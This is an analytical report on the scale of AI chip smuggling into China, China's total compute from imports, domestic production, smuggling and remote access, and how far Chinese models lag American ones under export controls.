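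Grunewald and Aird predicted how smuggling would work much better than they predicted its scale. They described two routes, one using many shell companies that each bought a few chips from distributors, and the other using a few real cloud companies as fronts to buy in bulk. They expected the second route to move about nine times as many chips, and they listed Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Taiwan among the likely countries. Their estimate of the scale was wrong partly because they relied on a sense that smuggling in bulk is harder than it looks from a distance, and it turned out to be easier. They also assumed in their cost estimate that smugglers would charge just enough to break even, but the real mark-ups probably attracted many more people to the trade.

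The earlier underestimate suggests that the researchers who built these models didn't tend to exaggerate the problem, but it doesn't prove that today's estimates are also too low.

### Unproved cases, double counting and missing chips

Most of the evidence consists of allegations. A broker in the Supermicro case has pleaded guilty since Epoch AI published its estimate, which strengthens the largest case, but no court has established the full quantity. A sceptic could count only the $510 million of Supermicro servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China, and none of Megaspeed's chips. Adding the smaller cases and applying Epoch AI's 80% adjustment for accuracy gives about 46,000 H100e. If 25% of smuggled chips were detected, the total would still be about 180,000 H100e.

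Double counting is a limited problem. The brokers in the minor cases may have been reselling servers from one of the big schemes, but the minor cases make up only a tenth of the alleged total. Overlap between the diversion and resale evidence doesn't inflate the estimate, because Epoch AI averages the two instead of adding them.

A more serious problem is that the hand calculation may include chips that never reached China, especially Megaspeed's. Nvidia's audit found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported, and the other 50,000 are the ones Epoch AI lists. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, according to Grunewald. But Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia's lawyer had halted shipments when Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let staff inspect some boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after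 chip checks* (2026). If all 50,000 were in those warehouses, the hand calculation would fall by about 180,000 H100e.

However, in a November 2026 report on Jensen Huang's dealings with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, The Information reported that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, including 240,000 banned chips that went to China, mostly H100s and H200s. If this is true, the figure includes Megaspeed's missing chips, and the shipments all took place by the end of 2025, then the corrected total of known cases would roughly double, from 152,000 to about 300,000 H100e. At a detection rate of 25%, the estimate for the whole trade would rise to 1.2 million H100e. Alternatively, the trade could be about as large as Epoch AI estimated, with half of it already known.

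The 240,000 figure warrants caution because it rests on the word of two people who know her. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) points out that the network sold remote access as well as hardware, and that the account did not establish how much physically reached China.

Documents confirm far fewer chips than alleged. New York Times reporters matched serial numbers in Chinese loan filings to servers with restricted chips, and found nearly 400 at companies tied to Alice Huang and her family, 28 of them with Blackwell chips (The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026)). At eight accelerators each, those servers would hold around 3,200 chips, a little over 1% of the alleged number. The filings prove that some of these chips arrived, but they list only machines that borrowers had pledged as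 collateral, so they would not reveal most of the trade.

### After 2025

The CNAS estimate covers only 2024, and the other two stop at the end of 2025. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. American prosecutors broke up the Supermicro route in March, and Megaspeed came under criminal investigation. Chinese buyers also had a legal alternative for the first time since the H20, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China under the new licences.

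On the other hand, 40,000 is small compared with the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025, and the US still bans sales of the Blackwell chips that Chinese buyers most want. Taiwan's case over B300 servers suggests that smugglers have moved on to newer models, which add more computing power per chip. If 2026 repeated Epoch AI's median for 2025, the cumulative total would pass 1.1 million H100e by the end of the year. This is not a forecast, and the 2026 figure could be much lower because several big networks have been disrupted.

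## How much computing power can China reach from all sources?

At the end of 2025, China could probably reach about three million H100e. Roughly two-thirds of that came from chips in China, and the rest from chips that Chinese companies owned or rented in foreign data centres. The most complete public count is ChinaTalk's from spring 2026, which estimates each of the four sources separately.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
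|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 raises the total to about 3.05 million. ChinaTalk's range for the total is probably too wide, since its ends match the sums of the four lower bounds and the four upper bounds. If the errors in the four estimates are unrelated, a range of about 2.2 to 4 million is more reasonable.

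Two other estimates provide a rough check on the total. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute Chinese AI companies would need for the work they do. It also got about 2.8 million H100e, though its author admits to a good deal of guessing. The other estimate comes from an official Chinese speech, cited in a reader's comment under the original article, which put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second) at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so this could mean 1.6 million H100e or only 0.8 million. The larger number is fairly close to the total of about two million inside China from the counts.

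### Legal imports and the H200s in Hong Kong

Legal imports are the best-measured source, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. In ChinaTalk's count, the A100s that China bought before October 2022 provide 62,000 H100e, the A800 provides 38,000 and the H800 provides 116,000. Nvidia sold far more H20s, about 1.5 million, but each equals just 0.15 H100e, so together they provide 224,000. AMD's chips add another 22,000.

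Epoch AI notes that H20 sales never properly recovered from the American ban of April 2025, because China restricted imports of the chip after the United States allowed sales again.

Beijing also limited purchases of the H200 in 2026, on a larger scale. Washington approved sales of up to 100,000 chips to each of ten Chinese companies, according to Kuai Keji's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). An H200 counts as one H100e, so American policy would have allowed about a million H100e. But in July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training and should use Chinese chips for inference where possible. Approvals would reportedly total perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import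 approval* (2026).

Two unnamed people told the reporters that about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. If they are right, the Chinese government was holding back more computing power than Chinese companies had legally imported since 2020.

The figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, though. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In the previous quarter, H200s for China made up less than 1% of $89 billion in data-centre revenue. At $30,000 a chip, revenue from the two quarters would cover at most 110,000 H200s, while 600,000 would have cost about $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips as sold, or the number in the two sources may be wrong.

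Either way, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why. Nvidia can afford the loss, since the $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter.

Chinese companies have also tried to buy a weaker chip that complies with the American limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. If each card performed like an H20, which is only a guess, the full order would provide 450,000 H100e. But Nvidia might fill only 5–10% of the orders, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Expected deliveries then fell to tens of thousands of cards by early 2027 because Nvidia can't make them fast enough, according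 to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). Fifty thousand cards at the H20's rating would add 7,500 H100e, too little to affect any estimate of the total.

### What limits Chinese production

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the computing power that Chinese manufacturers had produced by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips (202,000 H100e) and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips (499,000 H100e). Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, is second with 70,500 H100e. Cambricon has 44,000, Hygon 27,000 and Baidu's Kunlunxin 26,000, and five smaller companies have about 37,000 between them.

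Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2025 chips come to about 450,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the average rating of the Ascends in ChinaTalk's count, or more if most were 910Cs. The 2026 chips come to 880,000 H100e. Huawei's output is growing quickly, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, about 26 times Huawei's total.

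Part of the reason is that export controls deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newer chips, has to expose the same layer several times with older machines to print fine enough lines, which slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that advantage until at least 2030.

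Many of the chips SMIC makes don't work. A single defect can ruin a die, the piece of silicon that holds a processor's circuits, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random with density *D*, the share of working dies (the yield) is about e^(−*DA*) for dies of area *A*. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. For the chip's successor, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres, probably to improve the yield.

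If there were one defect for every five square centimetres of silicon (an invented figure), about 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. A wafer also holds about two-thirds more of the smaller dies, so it would supply nearly three times as many working ones. However, each smaller die has less room for circuits, and Huawei's newest chip has only about half the arithmetic speed of an H100.

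Even so, China can probably make more processor dies than it can turn into finished accelerators. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, forecast that SMIC's advanced production lines would process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of them for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. SMIC has other customers and products, but Huawei would need only about three million dies for 1.5 million two-die chips.

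The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. An accelerator without enough memory bandwidth wastes time waiting for data. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

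China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, has only begun to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how little CXMT can supply so far. The last column counts each 910C as 0.77 H100e, as ChinaTalk does, and each 950 as 0.5.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
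| Ascend 910C | Samsung stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 14% of the computing power in the table. Half of the chips use slower memory. These are suited to processing a user's prompt but are worse at generating the answer, which requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly. More than 40% of the computing power depends on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied.

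Some of Huawei's processor dies are also foreign. The Entity List bars TSMC from supplying Huawei, but dies that TSMC made for other customers ended up in Huawei's Ascend processors. In the best-known case, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo in 2024 after a die matching one of Sophgo's orders turned up in a Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found TSMC dies and Korean memory inside. The 910C accounts for 499,000 of the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk lists as Chinese production, so a large part of this "domestic" total may have depended on dies obtained by evading the controls. Smuggling estimates leave out these dies because they count finished accelerators.

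Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about one million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei could also smuggle in HBM, which is small and valuable. But even if it smuggled in ten times as much as Chinese factories supplied that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

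### Remote access

Chinese companies may get more computing power from foreign data centres than from any single source at home. ChinaTalk's median estimate of this foreign capacity is about one million H100 equivalents. Its simulation adds up the likely sizes of the clusters Chinese companies have built abroad and the capacity they rent from others, then scales up the total to allow for undiscovered access. The largest unknown is a cluster for ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Alibaba and Tencent also have projects in Southeast Asia. For American and European data centres, the estimate relies on tender documents and news reports. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves firms headquartered in China, but none would say.

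*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that commercial clouds held about nine million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so there is plenty to rent. ChinaTalk's median would be about a ninth of the cloud total, and the top of its range about a fifth. Neither is impossible, and an estimate this loose could be wrong by several hundred thousand H100e.

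Some chips may be counted in the wrong category. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers used them there, they should count as remote access rather than smuggling, but China's total would hardly change.

Renting chips abroad gives a Chinese customer less secure access than having them in China, because a government or the chips' owner can cut the customer off. In November 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand to close this route, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). But while the rental lasts, the customer may have access to newer hardware than it could legally import.

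### China's share of the world's compute at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that China had about 1.2 million H100e inside the country from legal imports and domestic production. The study found smuggling allegations involving nearly 300,000 H100e, which it put at about a quarter of that supply. ChinaTalk's figure is higher, at 1.37 million, probably because it includes smaller Chinese chipmakers, while Huawei is the only Chinese manufacturer in Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. Without the smaller chipmakers, ChinaTalk's count falls to 1.16 million.

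The table adds Epoch AI's smuggling estimates to the 1.2 million and compares the result with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide.

| Smuggled (H100e) | Total in China | Smuggled share of the total | China's share of the world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 1.49 million | 19% | 7% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.86 million | 35% | 9% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 2.8 million | 57% | 14% |

Smuggling is a useful supplement to legal supply in the lowest row of the table, but it provides most of the computing power in China in the highest row. China has a small share of the world's stock of computing power in every row. Adding remote access and the smaller Chinese chipmakers to the middle row brings China's total to about 3.1 million H100e, or 15% of the world's stock.

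Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the stock that Epoch AI tracks, or about 14 million H100e. Chinese companies rent some of those chips, so a few are counted in both the American and Chinese totals. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than four million H100e. The total computing power that Chinese companies, universities and government bodies could reach was therefore of the same order as what those three American companies used.

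Not all of these chips were running. Epoch AI assumes that chips start operating about three months after sale, which would leave about 16 million H100e in use worldwide. Chinese buyers face a similar delay, and perhaps a longer one for chips that arrive through several middlemen.

### Why equal H100e are not equally useful

Huawei's chips tend to perform worse in practice than their H100e ratings. ChinaTalk counts a 910C as 0.77 H100e, but researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that it performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate, the 650,000 910Cs would be worth 390,000 H100s instead of 499,000.

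Software is one cause. Nvidia has spent years fixing problems that demanding customers found in CUDA, its software for programming its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature, and DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips after failing to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. This disadvantage may shrink as more Chinese developers use Ascends and report problems.

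Networking is another cause. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, every chip can simultaneously send data to the others at 900 gigabytes a second. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends at 400 gigabytes a second each, and a system due at the end of 2026 will link 8,192. At that size Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so messages between distant chips share links that may become congested. A well-organised workload can keep most of its traffic between neighbouring chips, but that again depends on the software.

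The larger systems also need more electricity. CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware. A country with spare generating capacity can supply the extra power, but it still has to build the substations and cooling.

Smuggled chips are excellent and have good software, but Nvidia won't repair them. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can fix faults in a large cluster. Its count also doesn't account for wear, so some of the older A100s it includes may have already failed. Buyers who can't get official spare parts can take them from other servers, but this slowly reduces the number of working servers.

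How concentrated the chips are matters at least as much as their total computing power. xAI had about as much computing power as smugglers had brought into China, and it could use most of its chips to train one model. The smuggled chips had gone to many separate buyers, some of whom took only a few servers. A thousand companies with 660 chips each cannot train a frontier model together, although they can run finished models. A single licensed batch of 10,000 H200s is enough for a serious training run. At a realistic 40% of its theoretical speed, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months.

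ChinaTalk seems too pessimistic in arguing that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, probably prevents Chinese companies from using their foreign compute for large training runs. Chips training a model together need to communicate quickly, but in a large cluster such as the one in Johor they are all in the same place. An engineer in Beijing who starts a training run there only has to wait a fraction of a second longer for a reply. Latency would be an obstacle to combining small clusters in different countries. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than latency.

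Measuring in H100e can understate China's computing power for inference, which is running trained models for users. At inference, China's 1.5 million H20s could be worth about 1.5 million H100s, nearly seven times their value in H100e. China is therefore better supplied for inference than for training.

### Three cases for the end of 2026

No published count covers the end of 2026, so the estimates below start from the end of 2025 and add a year of new chips. On the grey market, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan in October, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. That is over $110,000 per chip, while smugglers charged about $50,000 for an H100 in 2024. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan. Demand has risen too, but prices this high suggest that smugglers are bringing in fewer chips than buyers want. The central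 case therefore assumes less smuggling than in 2025.

These are the assumptions, with the low, central and high cases in that order:

- **Stock at the end of 2025:** the bottom, middle and top of ChinaTalk's ranges, except for smuggling, where Epoch AI's range applies. No chips wear out.
- **Legal imports in 2026:** 40,000 H100e, which is Grunewald's estimate of the H200s that entered mainland China; 100,000, close to what Nvidia's revenue implies; or 200,000, the most that Beijing was reportedly willing to approve.
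- **Huawei's production in 2026:** 600,000, 880,000 or 1.3 million H100e. The central figure is Epoch AI's.
- **Other Chinese production in 2026:** 100,000, 250,000 or 350,000 H100e. In the central case, the smaller companies keep their present size relative to Huawei.
- **Smuggling in 2026:** 100,000, 300,000 or 800,000 H100e, compared with Epoch AI's median of 480,000 for 2025.
- **Remote access:** grows by a third, doubles, or grows two and a half times, which is the pace of the world stock. The November restrictions came too late to affect the year much.
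- **World stock:** 50 million H100e in all three cases, from 20 million doubling every nine months.
- **Leading US developer:** 4.2 million H100e in all three cases. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had just under four million at the end of 2025 and xAI had about 660,000, the other two averaged at most 1.7 million. The assumption is that the leader had about that much and grew as fast as the world stock.

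| Million H100e (end of 2025 + added in 2026) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.40 + 0.04 | 0.46 + 0.10 | 0.57 + 0.20 |
| Domestic production | 0.56 + 0.70 | 0.90 + 1.13 | 1.10 + 1.65 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.29 + 0.10 | 0.66 + 0.30 | 1.60 + 0.80 |
| Remote access | 0.60 + 0.20 | 1.03 + 1.03 | 1.80 + 2.70 |
| China's total | 2.9 | 5.6 | 10.4 |
| Share of the world stock | 6% | 11% | 21% |
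| Multiple of a leading US developer | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The low and high cases are deliberately extreme, because each assumes that all sources turn out low or high together. In the central case, China's computing power grows by more than 80% in a year, but its share of the world's total falls from about 15% to 11%. The whole country has about a third more computing power than one leading American company, and has to divide it among ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and all other Chinese users.

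If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, the central total would rise by about a tenth. An error in the remote-access estimate could change the total much more, because remote access accounts for half of the difference between the central and high cases.

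## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

In 2026, most tests put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. A compute shortage probably explains part of that gap. Money, talent and access to American models also affect it, so the gap is a poor measure of what the controls have achieved.

### How far behind the models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December using the Progress Index, a combined benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 now led with 368.

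A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and would have been 52 days if counted to 23 October, when customers could first use the model online.

Score gaps vary even more. In October, Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

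The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ. It finds the values that best fit the results, assuming that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−δ))). On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving.

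DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, but can't easily do so for tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

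Epoch AI has the longest series, which compares the best Chinese and American models on each day using an index of many benchmarks. For 2026, it instead gives the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds a model that the Beijing company released in June.

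| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023–25 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, which performed similarly | 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 3 months |

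Some observers think the gap between American and Chinese AI has gone. Stanford's AI Index called it "effectively closed" in April 2026, when Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026)). That figure is based on scores from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers (Fortune, 2026). Votes are a weak test of difficult tasks, because most people's questions are easy enough for several models to answer well. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in similar terms in July. But American and British government testers found the same model "significantly below" the frontier at cyber tasks such as writing exploits (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

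All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), warned in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that Chinese firms publish many of their best models while American firms mostly keep theirs closed. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the public one, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

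### Signs that compute is holding developers back

Tang also said that the gap "may in fact be widening". The remark is more credible because his company was raising money from investors at the time, which gave him reason to sound optimistic, but such a warning can also help win state support. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a House committee that access to compute constrained Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups. He attributed this to both the export controls and a lack of capital.

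The size of training runs supports the same conclusion. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 models. The estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative. The last column shows how long each run would take on 10,000 H100s working at 40% of their theoretical 8-bit speed.

| Model | Developer | Training operations | Days on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 720 |
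| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 22 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek (China) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 5–6 |

OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute on GPT-5 as Moonshot used on Kimi K2 Thinking. Yet China has more than enough chips for a six-day run on 10,000 of them, since it had around two million H100e at home by the end of 2025. The shortage must therefore affect other work. The stock-market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai show that final runs take a minority of research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Most of the rest goes on experiments, including failed ones. A developer with few chips can complete the final run but tries fewer ideas before it, and also has to keep chips free for its customers.

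Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It is unclear how much of this spending gap is due to the controls, because nobody knows how many more chips the two Chinese companies would have bought without them.

Delayed releases are weaker evidence. In February 2026, American officials expected DeepSeek's next model within about a week, but V4 Pro didn't come out until late April. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that from late July until K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Chinese developers released faster, cheaper versions of their models but no flagships. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched major models in those months. A lack of chips could explain the pause, but some critics blamed new American defences against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).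 *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was a further-trained version of K3. Improving an existing model takes much less compute than training a new one, but American companies do it too.

A company short of chips might also raise prices to limit demand. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text) for K3, compared with $4 for the earlier K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But K3 is nearly three times as large, so it costs more to run, and Moonshot then charged only $10 for the better K3.1 Pro. Moonshot therefore doesn't seem to have set these prices to limit demand.

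Chinese companies' orders in 2026 are stronger evidence of a compute shortage. If they had enough compute, they would not have paid grey-market prices for H200s or ordered millions of a much weaker Nvidia card. Beijing caused some of that shortage by restricting H200 imports.

### Doing more with less

Still, Chinese developers have built strong models with modest computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for o1. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

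Much of the saving comes from using only part of a model at a time. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight used. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion for each token, so training it on 36 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Using every weight would have taken about 5 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek also found a way to compress the data a model stores about earlier text, which saves memory, and a way to train reasoning with less computation by grading each answer against other answers to the same question.

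American developers can copy published methods, though, and they also use sparse models. Epoch AI argues that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the side with less compute more. If two developers with a tenfold difference in compute both become twice as efficient, the difference is still tenfold. Developers with more compute may even gain more, since they can test new methods at scale and some methods work better in larger models. Epoch AI thinks distillation is the main exception, and guesses that it offsets a good part of a tenfold gap but not all.

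The falling cost of a given capability also helps both sides. Chinese developers can reach last year's frontier with fewer chips, while American developers use the same savings to advance further. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as good as GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025. By April 2026, OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, was nearly as good. DeepSeek's model was cheaper to use on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. That is a real advantage, but it hardly makes up for a tenfold shortage.

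Still, the public gap has not grown as the compute gap might suggest. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, called this "surprising", especially from the second half of 2025 onwards, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. He also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, so benchmarks may understate the difference.

### Did DeepSeek train on smuggled Blackwells?

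In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people with knowledge of the matter who said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. They said smugglers installed servers in data centres in countries that could legally buy them, took the servers apart after an inspection, and shipped the pieces to China. The smugglers preferred eight-chip servers because these are easier to move, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Nvidia called the idea "farfetched" and said it had seen no substantiation (*DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*).

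A senior Trump administration official made a similar allegation in February 2026, in a Reuters story carried by Arab News. The official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, and would remove technical traces of the American chips. The official would not say how the government got its information or how DeepSeek got the chips. DeepSeek did not respond, and Nvidia declined to comment.

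The story is more likely true than not. It fits the smuggling methods prosecutors describe elsewhere, and the official named a location that the newspaper had not. But the two accounts may share sources, and no public document or serial number confirms either. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel's approval covered more than a hundred companies, so it does not prove smuggling either.

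If the allegation is true, the controls failed to keep the best American chips from one of China's most capable developers. An inspection failed too, because the smugglers waited for it to finish. The quantity would still be small compared with all smuggling into China. For illustration, 5,000 Blackwells would provide 12,500 H100e, about 2% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the total. But in one data centre, at the same 40% of theoretical speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in 12 days, more than twice what Epoch AI estimates for any of DeepSeek's 2025 models.

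It would also mean that DeepSeek still depended on American hardware. A company with a good domestic alternative has little reason to pay a high price for dismantled servers that come without manufacturer support. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells "underscores" China's shortage of its own chips. DeepSeek had also reportedly failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascends. Even if DeepSeek did have the Blackwells, its model was still eight months behind by CAISI's estimate.

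### Did the controls help Huawei?

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both argued that selling American chips to China discourages Huawei and others from trying harder to catch up. Before the controls, a company like Tencent had little reason to buy Huawei's chips, which were worse and had worse software. Once it can't buy Nvidia's chips, its purchases fund Huawei's next design and its engineers help find the bugs.

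Sales have shifted from Nvidia to Chinese manufacturers. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and that October he said it had fallen to zero. He was lobbying against the controls, but chip counts also show the shift. By the end of 2025, Chinese manufacturers had supplied about two-thirds of the computing power lawfully sold in China. In the central case for 2026, they supply over 90% of new lawful compute, or about three-quarters of all new compute if smuggled chips are included.

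Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted this industry anyway. It set out to build one in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the controls on accelerators. Beijing has also kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell, so China now protects Huawei's market. Critics can answer that Beijing could refuse them only because the controls had already forced Chinese buyers to develop an alternative. America's 2025 ban on the H20 also showed those buyers that a legal supply can end suddenly.

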